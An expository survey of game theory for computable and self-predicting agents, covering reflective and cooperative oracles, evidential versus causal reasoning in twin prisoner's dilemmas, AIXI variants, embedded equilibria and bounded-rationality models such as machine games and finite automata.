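Kusum's results suggest that she could also learn something about an opponent outside the class. Suppose that every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable rule. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn this simple pattern. Kusum proved that the mixture built with a reflective oracle always learns it.

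The proof compares the mixture with a hybrid forecaster, which applies the rule where there is one and copies the mixture's forecasts everywhere else. The hybrid can look up those forecasts through the oracle, so it belongs to the class and has some weight in the mixture. That weight limits how much better than the mixture the hybrid can do over the whole infinite sequence. The limit depends on the length of the rule's description plus a constant. If that sum is 100 bits, the expected number of times the mixture's forecasts miss the rule by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500.

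The same method works for rules that only set limits, such as "the next bit is 1 with probability between 0.6 and 0.8". These rules resemble the hypotheses of infra-Bayesianism, which specify part of an opponent's behaviour and leave the rest open. So if Bob uses another oracle but always cooperates after Alice cooperates, Alice can learn to predict this. However, Kusum's theorem covers only prediction and doesn't show that players who predict this way will reach an equilibrium.

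### Who chooses the equilibrium

In many games the oracle's rules allow several equilibria. Suppose two drivers each choose left or right and get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Each driver in effect asks the oracle whether the other is more likely to keep left. The oracle can correctly answer yes to both, so that both keep left, or no to both, so that both keep right. The rules also allow it to answer each driver with a fair coin toss, in which case they collide half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that for every Nash equilibrium of a finite game there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it.

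Slepnev was at first excited by the approach but lost interest because, he argued, the oracle would itself have to steer the players towards good outcomes to get anything better than mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. He came to see it as one more solution imposed from above. The case for the oracle is that equilibrium follows without anyone having to assume it, since each agent only maximises expected utility and reasons about the other agents as it does about everything else.

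In the drivers' game, utility maximisation explains why each driver's choice is a best reply to the other's, but not why they keep left. They would maximise utility just as well by keeping right, and only the choice of oracle determines which side they choose.

In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) proposed an oracle that, when several sets of answers would be consistent, gives one whose outcome is Pareto optimal for the programs involved. This includes only programs that refer to each other, so an outsider who wants two players to defect has no influence on the answers they get.

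A cooperative oracle would stop the drivers from tossing coins, but it would still have to select one side of the road. In the prisoner's dilemma it can't help two plain utility maximisers, because defecting is better for each of them whatever the other does, and the oracle's answers must be true. It can help programs that reciprocate. Suppose each player asks the oracle whether the other is more likely to cooperate than to defect, then cooperates if the answer is yes and defects if it is no. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent, and the cooperative oracle selects cooperation. As with FairBot, this requires that someone has already chosen the reciprocating program.

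Garrabrant stopped the series of posts because a co-author was turning it into a formal paper. A later post, *Distributed Cooperation*, describes a procedure for finding a Pareto-optimal equilibrium in games with any number of players and moves.

### How long the oracle would take

No program can act as a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one such oracle is limit-computable. Their program lists all possible questions and works in stages. At stage k, it chooses a probability of answering yes for each of the first k questions, in multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It then runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks whether the answers have broken a rule so far. If no choice works, it revises earlier answers. Each stage has finitely many choices, so the program revises it only finitely often, and the answers converge to those of a reflective oracle.

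So no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. If one could, it could also compute this particular oracle's answers closely enough to work out, without randomness, the oracle's answer about a given program. We could then write a program that works out the oracle's answer about itself and does the opposite. Because this program would never toss a coin, no answer from the oracle would be consistent.

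The players' strategies are also limit-computable, but this doesn't bound the running time. Even at stage 10, there are about 10³⁰ possible tables of answers. Leike and colleagues describe the solution as purely theoretical but hope it will lead to practical methods.

A much faster method for all games is unlikely, because the oracle's answers reveal Nash equilibria. According to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), computing an equilibrium is intractable even for two players with a payoff table. After seven decades of attempts, researchers know of no tractable learning rule that reaches an equilibrium in every game from every starting point.

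Vanessa Kosoy's *optimal predictors* are a counterpart of reflective oracles for agents with limited computing time. An optimal predictor runs in polynomial time, and no other polynomial-time program can improve on its average accuracy by more than an amount that shrinks towards zero as the problems get larger. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) sets out the theory and reports that some systems of these predictors estimate quantities that depend on the predictors themselves.

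*Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems* applies optimal predictors to games. Each player has a model of the others and uses an optimal predictor to estimate the expected utility of every action. The predictors have to predict one another, as the players do with a reflective oracle. Kosoy proved that players who take the action with the highest estimate reach a bounded version of an approximate Nash equilibrium. No player could gain more than a vanishing amount by switching to another strategy that runs within the same computational limits. A better strategy may exist, but finding it would take more computation than the player has.

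Kosoy also considers players who favour better actions without always taking the best one. Their behaviour changes gradually as the estimates change, whereas a strict maximiser may switch actions because of a tiny difference. For these players, suitable predictors exist if each program receives some fixed *advice*, which is extra information that the program doesn't have to compute.

One commenter on the post thought this approach would be better to work with than reflective oracles, because any new complications would be real phenomena that the oracle had hidden. But the commenter expected players to need computing power exponential in the size of the game to get close to an equilibrium. Kosoy replied that the number of strategies is fixed in these theorems, and that the difficulty comes from payoffs that are hard to compute. For games with many strategies, a known algorithm finds ε-equilibria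 in more than polynomial but less than exponential time.

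## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy: agents that predict their own actions

Agents that share a reflective oracle can predict each other, but each still treats its own action as a free input that carries no information about the other players. That assumption is hard to defend when another player is an exact copy.

In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, which the philosopher David Lewis discussed in 1979, a program plays one round against a copy of itself. Both are deterministic and receive the same input, so they always make the same move. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Neither can see or influence the other's move.

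*Evidential decision theory* recommends the action with the highest expected utility given that the agent takes it. If the agent cooperates, its copy does too, so the theory recommends cooperation. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an action only by its effects and holds everything else fixed, including the copy's move, so it recommends defection.

The disagreement remains when the other player is similar but not an exact copy. Suppose Bob makes the same move as Alice with probability p, whichever move she makes. For an evidential reasoner, cooperating is worth 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p, and defecting is worth 1p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p. Cooperating is therefore better when p exceeds 5/7, or about 0.714.

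| p | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

A causal reasoner needs only the probability q that Bob cooperates, which doesn't depend on Alice's move. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q, so the more confident Alice is that Bob will cooperate, the more she gains by defecting.

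The evidential threshold depends on the payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, taking only the large box has the higher evidential value if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, because the large box can hold far more than the small one.

### Why an agent needs beliefs about its own actions

An evidential reasoner treats its own action as evidence, so it must give each possible action a probability above zero. AIXI assigns no probabilities to its actions because its hypotheses take actions as inputs and predict only *percepts*, the observations and rewards it receives. It therefore shifts weight between hypotheses when a percept arrives, but never because of the action it just took.

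Suppose Alice assigns probability α to Bob running her own program, and otherwise takes his program to be unrelated to hers. She also thinks any program is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If she cooperates, Bob certainly cooperates if he is running her program, and cooperates with probability 1/2 if he isn't. The probability that he matches her is α + (1 − α)/2, which exceeds 5/7 when α exceeds 3/7. Alice can do this calculation only if she is uncertain about what her own program will output.

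She has a second reason to hold such beliefs, even if she rejects evidential decision theory. Bob is trying to predict her, so to predict him well, she must know what someone in his position would expect her to do.

### Joint AIXI and Self-AIXI

The most direct way to give AIXI beliefs about its own actions is to make it predict actions and percepts as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analysed this agent, which they call *joint AIXI*, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Its hypotheses are programs that output alternating actions and percepts. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to the programs that predicted that action, then looks at which percepts they predict. This is a form of evidential decision theory.

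Joint AIXI's method of choosing actions is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so those hypotheses may not include its own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. In their simple test environment, the reward is 1 when the action is 1 and 0 when the action is 0. For some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor still fails to learn this rule, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of rewards falls to zero. AIXI's ordinary mixture would keep that probability above some fixed positive number. This is the failure on repeated bits that Kusum's mixture avoids by using a reflective oracle.

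A small change that helps is to rescale the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1. They otherwise add up to less than 1, because some programs stop or run forever without producing the next symbol. If the predictor assigns 0.3 to a 1 and 0.1 to a 0, dividing both by 0.4 gives 0.75 and 0.25. With this correction, the predictor learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments with chance events, but they leave the question open. It is also unclear how well joint AIXI itself would do, since it may never take the actions that an adversary would pick.

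They also mention a compromise in which an agent uses the same programs but judges each one only by how well it predicts percepts, not actions. This mixture includes the evidential hypotheses but weighs them by a causal standard.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps two separate mixtures, one over environments and one over the policies it might be running. The second mixture serves as its self-model. AIXI plans its entire future, whereas Self-AIXI compares only its next actions and assumes that it will then behave as the self-model predicts. It often chooses a slightly better action than the self-model predicts. As the self-model learns to predict these improvements, planning one step ahead with it amounts to planning two steps ahead, then three, and so on.

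Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI under certain assumptions, one of which is that its self-model gives some weight to the policy it actually follows. They did not construct a class of policies that satisfies this assumption. Finding one is another grain of truth problem. Wyeth and colleagues solved it by using the class of strategies they had built from a reflective oracle, which gave them a self-predictive agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

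Self-AIXI judges an untried action by how well it expects to behave afterwards. If its self-model predicts foolish behaviour after that action, the action looks bad, so the agent never takes it and never corrects the prediction. Catt and colleagues had conjectured that this kind of problem would arise only in exotic cases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves the conjecture for priors based on program length. With an unfavourable choice of reference machine, an agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead may never learn to act optimally, even though its beliefs contain a grain of truth.

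Self-AIXI also keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. When it makes a move, it updates its beliefs about its own policy but not its beliefs about Bob, even if Bob is its copy.

### Hypotheses about whole universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a group based mainly at Google, combines the two kinds of belief. Each hypothesis is a *universe*, a program that describes the agent and its environment together, including any other agents. The agent updates its weights on these universes after each of its own actions and each percept. It then follows the policy that does best according to its predictions of percepts given its actions. The paper calls this an embedded best response, which is a best reply in the evidential sense.

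We can measure how much such an agent's beliefs connect itself with the rest of the world. Let w(π, ν) be the weight of the universe that combines policy π with environment ν, and let w(π) and w(ν) be the total weights of all universes containing each one. The degree of similarity is

S = log₂ [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) w(ν)) ]

Suppose Alice is sure that Bob is her copy and thinks their program is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The universe in which both cooperate has weight 1/2. Alice's cooperating and Bob's cooperating each have a total weight of 1/2, so their product is 1/4. The universe's weight is twice that product, so S is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If she thought the two programs were independent, S would be zero. The average of S over all universes is the *mutual information* between policy and environment. When S is zero for every universe, the agent acts exactly like an ordinary Bayesian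 agent with separate beliefs.

The word "similarity" is slightly misleading, because the formula measures any kind of dependence. If Alice were sure that Bob always did the opposite of what she does, S would also be 1 bit. She would then expect 0 from cooperating and 5 from defecting, so she would defect.

An agent can learn to predict faster when its beliefs about its own policy and another agent's policy are connected. If Alice's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and Bob runs a copy, one description covers both. The bound on her total prediction loss is then around 1,000 bits, compared with around 2,000 if she learned the two policies separately. These are upper bounds, so the actual saving may be smaller.

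For the same reason, a prior based on program length always connects agents with their environments. A universe in which two agents share a long subroutine needs to contain it only once. The paper proves that for every choice of reference machine, some pairs of policy and environment have a similarity as large as we like. But the theorem doesn't determine how similar Alice should think she and Bob are, or whether the connection is strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

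### How two copies come to cooperate

A worked example in the paper shows how much depends on the prior. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each assigns prior probability α to being matched with a copy, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being drawn independently from the prior over policies.

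With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it gives the copy hypothesis a probability above 1/2. The agents always make the same move, and each match is evidence that they are copies. Suppose α is 0.1, and the chance that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far halves with each round.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Chance that an unrelated policy would have done the same | Probability of a copy | Next move |
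|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | Defect |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.18 | Defect |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.47 | Defect |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.64 | Cooperate |

Both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. If instead policies that always defect against a defector make up a fifth of the prior, an unrelated opponent has at least a 20% chance of matching any run of mutual defection, so the probability that the opponent is a copy never rises above 0.36. Both agents then defect forever, even though they are copies.

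The paper argues that Occam's razor favours a large α, because the description of a universe with two identical agents is about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. This is true for any particular policy, but it doesn't determine α, because there are many more pairs of different policies than pairs of identical ones, and their small weights add up. The total weight of each kind depends on how many bits it takes to specify "use the same policy twice" rather than "use two policies". That number depends on the programming language, so the choice of reference machine, which can make AIXI behave badly, can also determine whether two copies cooperate.

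### A predictor that programs can consult about itself

These agents have a grain of truth if they give some weight to the universe that contains them. A reflective oracle makes this possible too. The paper also offers an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, which is a mixture over programs that can query the mixture's own predictions. A program supplies a history, a bit and a number p, and queries whether the inductor assigns a probability greater than p to that bit coming next. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random when the probability is exactly p. The paper proves that such an inductor exists for every prior of the required kind, but leaves open whether it is unique.

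The inductor leaves out the probability missing from programs that may run forever, whereas a reflective oracle completes their output. This makes the inductor closer to Solomonoff's original theory, but it has two restrictions. All agents that use it must have the same prior, and a program must limit the number of queries for its next bit of output before making any of them. This limit rules out exact planning over an infinite future, so the agents plan over a finite number of steps that grows with time, while their calculation errors shrink towards zero.

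### Equilibria when a move is evidence

In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers a different move assumes the other players' policies stay the same. The paper defines two equilibria without this assumption. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player chooses the best response to their own beliefs, treating their own move as evidence about the others' moves, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. An *embedded equilibrium* also requires the players to agree on what an unexpected move would indicate, based on a shared probability distribution over the universes possible in their situation.

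Mutual cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma is an embedded equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the players believe that both will cooperate with probability 0.99 and that both will defect with probability 0.01. If Alice defects, she concludes that Bob is defecting too and expects a payoff of 1, so she prefers to cooperate and get 3. The same reasoning works as the probability of mutual defection shrinks towards zero, and in the limit the players are correctly certain that both will cooperate.

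Embedded equilibrium extends Nash equilibrium. If the shared distribution treats the players as independent, every Nash equilibrium, including mutual defection, is also an embedded equilibrium.

The paper proves that players who learn about their universe approach such equilibria, much as Kalai and Lehrer's players approach a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that each player's beliefs give some weight to the true universe and a positive probability to every possible action after every history.

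| Setting | Further condition | What play approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated game with known payoffs and visible moves | None | An approximate subjective embedded equilibrium |
| The same | All players have the same mixture | An approximate embedded equilibrium |
| Unknown game with private observations | None | A subjective embedded equilibrium in which each player's private history acts as a correlated signal |

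Agents that use a reflective oracle meet the conditions in the last row. Agents that use the inductor meet a slightly weaker version, in which their replies are only approximately best. In both cases, the players must still share the same oracle or inductor.

### The causal theorist's reply

The paper defends evidential reasoning on the grounds that the agent is part of the world it predicts. Causal decision theory gives the right predictions when an agent intervenes in a system from outside. But when the agent is inside the world, its action is part of the process it predicts, and no outside intervention changes that action. On this view, ignoring what the action reveals about similar agents makes the agent's predictions worse.

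A causal theorist can accept all of this as an account of prediction and still reject it as an account of choice. An observer who sees Alice cooperate should expect her copy to cooperate, but it doesn't follow that Alice has a reason to cooperate. In the paper's own model of a repeated game, the players move independently in every possible universe, and their moves are correlated only because Alice is uncertain which universe she is in. Her move may be evidence that she is in a good universe, but it can't affect which universe she is in.

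Causal theorists often illustrate this with a gene that makes people want to smoke and also causes cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Not smoking would be evidence that one lacks the gene, but it would not prevent cancer. Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that smokers can already feel the urge, so giving in to it gives them no further evidence about their genes. However, the same reply can count against cooperating with a copy. If Alice knows her own program well enough to foresee its output, her move is no longer evidence about Bob's.

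Cooperating twins get 3 each, while defecting twins get 1 each. The causal theorist can answer that the cooperators were lucky to have opponents who cooperated, and that each would have got 5 by defecting alone. An evidential theorist will object that no copy can defect alone. The two sides disagree about which alternatives to compare, and the payoffs don't determine that.

They do agree about which program to choose before it is copied. That choice causes both copies to act as they do, so causal decision theory also recommends a program that will cooperate with its copy. An agent that follows causal decision theory would therefore want to bind itself before the copying, but would regret being bound when it played.

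Behaviour alone may not reveal which kind of reasoning an agent uses. The paper describes an ordinary Bayesian agent, with no beliefs about its own policy, that also learns to cooperate with its copy. One of the agent's hypotheses is that the environment copies its move. The two players' moves always match, so this hypothesis predicts perfectly, and the agent cooperates because it falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate.

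### Actions that the agent never takes

Evidential reasoning seems to avoid logical counterfactuals while the agent is uncertain which program it is. The agent can treat each action as evidence about that, so it never has to suppose anything impossible. As it learns, it becomes increasingly certain of its own behaviour, and in the limit it faces the same division by zero as the agent that is certain to take $5 instead of $10.

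The paper fills this gap by taking the limit of a series of beliefs in which the unused action has a small probability ε that shrinks to zero. The result depends on which series we pick. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε. If both defect in the remaining cases, defecting is worth 1 to Alice and she should cooperate. If she alone defects in those cases, defecting is worth 5 and she should defect. Both series end in certainty that both players cooperate, so no observation of cooperating players can show which is right.

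In an embedded equilibrium, the answer depends on the shared distribution, which comes from outside the game. The paper suggests it might reflect genetic kinship, or a designer's decision to make all the players run the same program. This is reasonable when we know the players are copies. Otherwise, whoever specifies the distribution has already answered the disputed question, just as someone does in Newcomb's problem by deciding which calls to the agent's program should vary together.

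A subjective embedded equilibrium allows each player to have their own beliefs about unused actions. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma with known payoffs, Alice still can't cooperate while Bob defects in such an equilibrium, because she would get 0 and she knows that defecting gives her at least 1. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both remain possible.

If the players also have to learn their rewards, the definition excludes almost nothing. The paper proves that in any environment, any deterministic policies form a subjective embedded equilibrium if each player has a suitable dogmatic prior. The same is true of the corresponding subjective Nash equilibrium. Evidential reasoning may make this problem worse, because an agent can treat its own departure from its policy as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

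Thompson sampling helps ordinary Bayesian agents escape beliefs like these, and the paper proposes adapting such methods. But experiments may mislead twins. If each occasionally defects because of its own private coin toss, it will usually find the other still cooperating and get 5. A learner that doesn't distinguish experiments from deliberate choices will conclude that defecting is better than cooperating. If both conclude this, they will both defect and get 1 each.

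### Training a language model on twin dilemmas

An experiment from August 2026 found a similar effect in the language model Kimi K2.6. The researchers wrote 32 prompts describing a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the same model reading the same text. In one, two vendors choose whether to hold their prices or slash them. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1.

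At each of 70 training steps, the model answered every prompt 16 times. Each answer's score was its average payoff against the other 15 answers to that prompt, and training reinforced answers that scored above the average of the 16. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, each cooperator scores about −0.07 and each defector about 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, even though 16 cooperators would score 1 each and 16 defectors would score 0.

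The scoring rates each answer while holding the other 15 fixed, which is the comparison a causal decision theorist would make. It also changes the game, because when all 16 answers agree, each is exactly average, whether they all cooperate or all defect. Training therefore never rewards the group for cooperating, and defection may be the right response to what the training reinforced, even for an agent that accounts for its similarity to the others.

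The training also changed the model's answers to general questions about decision theory. Across 1,000 samples, Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On 130 questions about attitudes to causal and evidential decision theory, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with the evidential theory to agreeing only with the causal one, and two moved the other way. When asked 20 times whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, the model never answered yes before training and answered yes 18 times after it.

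The researchers designed the environments to produce the effect with few resources, and they think it very unlikely that developers would train models on twin dilemmas this direct. Ordinary training with several agents might push models in the same direction, but the researchers expect that pressure to be weaker and noisier, and they have no good estimate of its size. Developers might also be able to reverse the effect with further training.

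## Rock, paper, scissors when computation has a price

Agents that consult an oracle get predictions without computing them. Real programs need time and memory, so a player may prefer a slightly worse move that takes far less work to find. Halpern and Pass (2014) study such players in *Algorithmic Rationality* using *machine games*. Each player chooses a program, and the player's utility depends on the moves that all the programs make and on how complex each program is. Complexity can mean running time, memory, length of code or a combination of these.

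Suppose you see a long odd number. You earn $2 for saying correctly whether it is prime, lose $1,000 for a wrong answer, and earn $1 for declining to answer. If computation is free, you should work out the answer, however long the number is. If working it out costs more than $1, you should decline.

A two-player game can lose all its equilibria when computation reduces the players' payoffs. In Halpern and Pass's version of rock, paper, scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Using a program that always makes the same move subtracts 1 from a player's payoff, and using one that randomises subtracts 2. The table gives Alice's payoff after these deductions against two of the programs Bob might choose.

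| Alice's program | Bob randomises equally | Bob always plays rock |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise equally | −2 | −2 |
| Always rock | −1 | −1 |
| Always paper | −1 | 0 |
| Always scissors | −1 | −2 |

Suppose Alice's program randomises. Some fixed move does at least as well against Bob's program and costs 1 less, so she would switch to it. The same is true for Bob, so in equilibrium both must use fixed moves. But whichever fixed moves they use, at least one player could gain by switching to the move that beats the other's. So no pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium. The argument works whenever the three fixed moves cost the same and randomising costs more.

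If both players choose rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, the most either can gain by switching programs is the extra amount deducted from their payoff for randomising. If that amount is 0.01, they are in an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01. In the example, ε is 1, half the difference between winning and losing, and no other pair of programs gets closer to equilibrium.

The problem can arise even when randomising does not itself reduce a player's payoff. Suppose a program's first 10,000 steps leave its payoff unchanged, but later steps reduce it. The program can toss a coin twice, play rock after two heads, paper after heads and tails, scissors after tails and heads, and start again after two tails. If it plays rock after five failed attempts, an opponent who always plays paper gains 1/1024 per game on average. More tosses shrink this advantage but never remove it, because a program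 that makes at most T tosses can only produce probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵀ, and 1/3 is not one of them. There is again no exact equilibrium, though there is a very close approximation.

### When equilibria return

Halpern and Pass proved that an equilibrium exists when all computation is free, provided that there are finitely many possible inputs and moves and a program can compute the payoffs and probabilities. This doesn't follow directly from Nash's theorem, because the equilibrium it guarantees might use probabilities that a program can't produce. They showed that some equilibrium always has computable probabilities, and that a program can produce these exactly if it can toss coins for as long as necessary.

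An equilibrium also exists if randomising is free but other computation is costly. Suppose each player chooses, possibly at random, from a finite list of deterministic programs. We can write a payoff table with one row or column per program, subtract the costs, and apply Nash's theorem. Halpern and Pass add that nobody needs to randomise if we interpret the probabilities as the other players' uncertainty about which program someone has chosen.

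Players can also use imperfect randomness if detecting the pattern takes too much computation. Professional tennis players switch between serving left and right too often for their serves to be random. Halpern and Pass model a server who stretches a few random bits into a long sequence with a *pseudorandom generator*, a program whose output no observer with sufficiently limited computing power can predict much better than chance. If the computation needed to look for a pattern would lower the receiver's payoff by more than the small advantage would raise it, the server uses the generator and the receiver doesn't try to guess. This is an equilibrium if such generators exist, as cryptographers generally believe.

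Charges for memory can make cooperation an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Ordinary game theory predicts constant defection, because both players will defect in the last round, which leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In Halpern and Pass's version, each player gains 3 from mutual cooperation and loses 3 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gains 5 and the other player loses 5. Each program receives its opponent's previous move, so tit for tat needs no memory. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 more but requires memory to count the rounds. With 50 rounds and a discount factor of 0.9, that gain is about 0.01 when discounted to the start. If the charge for that memory is higher, two tit-for-tat programs are in equilibrium.

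Halpern and Pass acknowledge that any computable set of strategies becomes an equilibrium if the alternatives are costly enough. Their framework therefore rules out very little until someone measures the costs. They suggest testing for a cost by giving players a counter that shows how many rounds remain. If the players then behave differently, remembering the round was probably costly for them.

### Players with a limited number of states

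An older approach limits program size instead of penalizing it. Each player is a finite automaton with a fixed list of states. Each state determines a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing.

Abraham Neyman introduced this approach to the prisoner's dilemma with a known last round in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the simplest version of his result, in which cooperation is an equilibrium if each player has at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds.

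For example, suppose the game lasts 100 rounds with the usual payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0, and Bob plays grim trigger. To cooperate 99 times and then defect, Alice's automaton must count the rounds, which takes a separate state for each one. With only 99 states, it can defect in round 99 at the latest. Alice then gains 2 in that round but loses 2 in round 100, so she is no better off, and defecting earlier is worse. If both players are limited to 99 states, neither can gain by switching from grim trigger.

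Neyman's theorem also covers automata that are large enough to count the rounds. For any whole number k, if the game is long enough and both automata's sizes lie between the kth root and the kth power of the number of rounds, some equilibrium gives each player an average within 1/k of the payoff for mutual cooperation. With k = 10, that is at least 2.9 per round. According to Halpern and Pass, the players in these equilibria must remember a short stretch of random moves, which takes up many of their states. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that such a pattern will collapse if there is any noise.

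Cooperation also requires a low enough bound on the automata's size. The survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* reports a theorem by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis that constant defection is the only equilibrium of an n-round game if both automata have at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states, which is about 6 × 10²⁹ states for 100 rounds. Below exponential sizes, limited memory makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman shows that long games between automata of moderately different sizes have almost the full range of equilibrium payoffs that the folk theorem allows in an infinite game.

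He also describes long games of matching pennies between automata of different sizes. Alice can choose a random sequence of n moves and repeat it forever, which takes n states. If Bob's automaton has many more than 2ⁿ states, it can test guesses about her sequence until it finds the right one, and then it wins every round. If the size of Bob's automaton grows more slowly than exponentially in n, he has almost no advantage in the long run. So for large n, reliably beating an n-state automaton takes exponentially many states, and an automaton of equal size has too few.

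A large automaton can normally do anything a small one can. *Will AI Trade?* (2025) drops this assumption for players who commit to a sequence of moves that eventually repeats. It defines a player's "rationality level" as the length of the repeating part, which the player can't shorten. A player with more computing power may therefore be unable to copy a player with less.

### Cooperation when every state costs something

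Cooperation is harder to sustain when players use automata with running costs. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (Muhammad and Joseph, 2026) considers an infinitely repeated game in which each player's utility is the average payoff minus a cost for every state of their automaton. Two grim triggers are no longer in equilibrium, because neither ever uses its punishing state, and either player could avoid that state's cost by switching to a one-state automaton that always cooperates. Tit for tat also needs two states, so it fails for the same reason. In Halpern and Pass's model, tit for tat needed no memory, so whether it is an equilibrium depends on which resources have a cost.

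Cooperation can survive if the players use the punishing states at the start. Muhammad and Joseph's "password" automaton defects a set number of times, then cooperates for as long as its opponent does. If the opponent departs from this pattern, the automaton starts again. With a password of two defections, two copies defect twice and then cooperate forever. Each copy uses all three of its states, so neither player can delete one without losing the cooperation. Against this automaton, a player who always defects gets 1, 1 and 5 in a repeating cycle, an average of 2.33, and needs only one state.

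| Cost per state | Password automaton | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.70 | 2.23 |
| 0.3 | 2.10 | 2.03 |
| 0.4 | 1.80 | 1.93 |

The two are equal at a cost of 1/3. Muhammad and Joseph's general formula shows that with these payoffs no other automata can sustain mutual cooperation at a higher cost.

This equilibrium assumes that the players can't replace their automata during the game. After the password, each player would do better to switch to a one-state automaton that always cooperates. But two such automata are not in equilibrium, since each player would then prefer to defect. If players can switch at any time, permanent mutual cooperation is therefore impossible at any positive cost. Two automata that alternate between cooperating and defecting, in opposite rounds, can still be in equilibrium. They average 2.5 each and keep using both their states. With these payoffs, they remain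 in equilibrium up to a cost of 1 per state, three times the limit for mutual cooperation.

Above a cost of 2, only constant defection survives. Muhammad and Joseph conjecture that the limit is actually 1, and searches of very small automata with several sets of payoffs support this. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) proved that if memory is costly but players can randomize by using mixed automata, the full range of folk-theorem outcomes is possible again.

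### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), define optimality for a single agent with limited computation. Let M be a machine and E a set of environments, each with a probability. A program is *bounded-optimal* if it has the highest expected value of all the programs that M can run:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that run on M

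If a computer with eight megabytes of memory played chess under tournament rules against some population of grandmasters, a program that searched for the perfect move would run out of time and lose. But the memory can hold only finitely many programs, about 2 to the power of 67 million, so at least one of them must have the best expected score. The standard can therefore always be met, unlike perfect rationality.

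Bounded optimality is a standard for whole programs rather than single actions. In the prime number game, the best program for one particular prime prints "prime" without calculating anything and earns $2, but it would do very badly on numbers in general. A bounded-optimal program has to do well on average over the numbers it may be given, so it may be one that always declines.

Russell and Subramanian work out the best programs for some simple tasks. Suppose an agent has three methods, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. It must answer at a random moment in the next ten seconds, using the best method it has completed. Running only the seven-second method is worth 0.21 on average, because it often doesn't finish in time. Running the two-second method and then the five-second one is worth 0.25.

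For harder tasks, "Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" proposes *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program meets this standard if, for some constant k, running it on a machine k times as fast gives results at least as good as any other program achieves on the original machine, in every sufficiently complex environment. The standard ignores constant factors in speed, much as computer scientists do when they compare algorithms. In the example with three methods, an agent that doesn't know when it must answer can try programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds in turn. On a machine four times as fast, it has the answer worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds, and at every moment it does at least as well as the best program on the slower machine.

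Both definitions take the environments as given, which is reasonable for a fixed population of grandmasters. But if Alice's opponent is a program that Bob chose in the same way, each player's best program depends on the other's. A pair of programs that are each best against the other is a Nash equilibrium of a machine game, and such a pair may not exist. In rock, paper, scissors on machines that can toss only a limited number of coins, Alice has a best program against each program Bob might choose, but there is no equilibrium. Letting Alice and Bob choose their programs at random guarantees an equilibrium, but that randomness has to come from outside the limited machines.

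Russell and Subramanian regard Neyman's theorem as essentially a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed. Neyman avoids the circularity by looking for an equilibrium from the start, but the players then have many equilibria to choose from.

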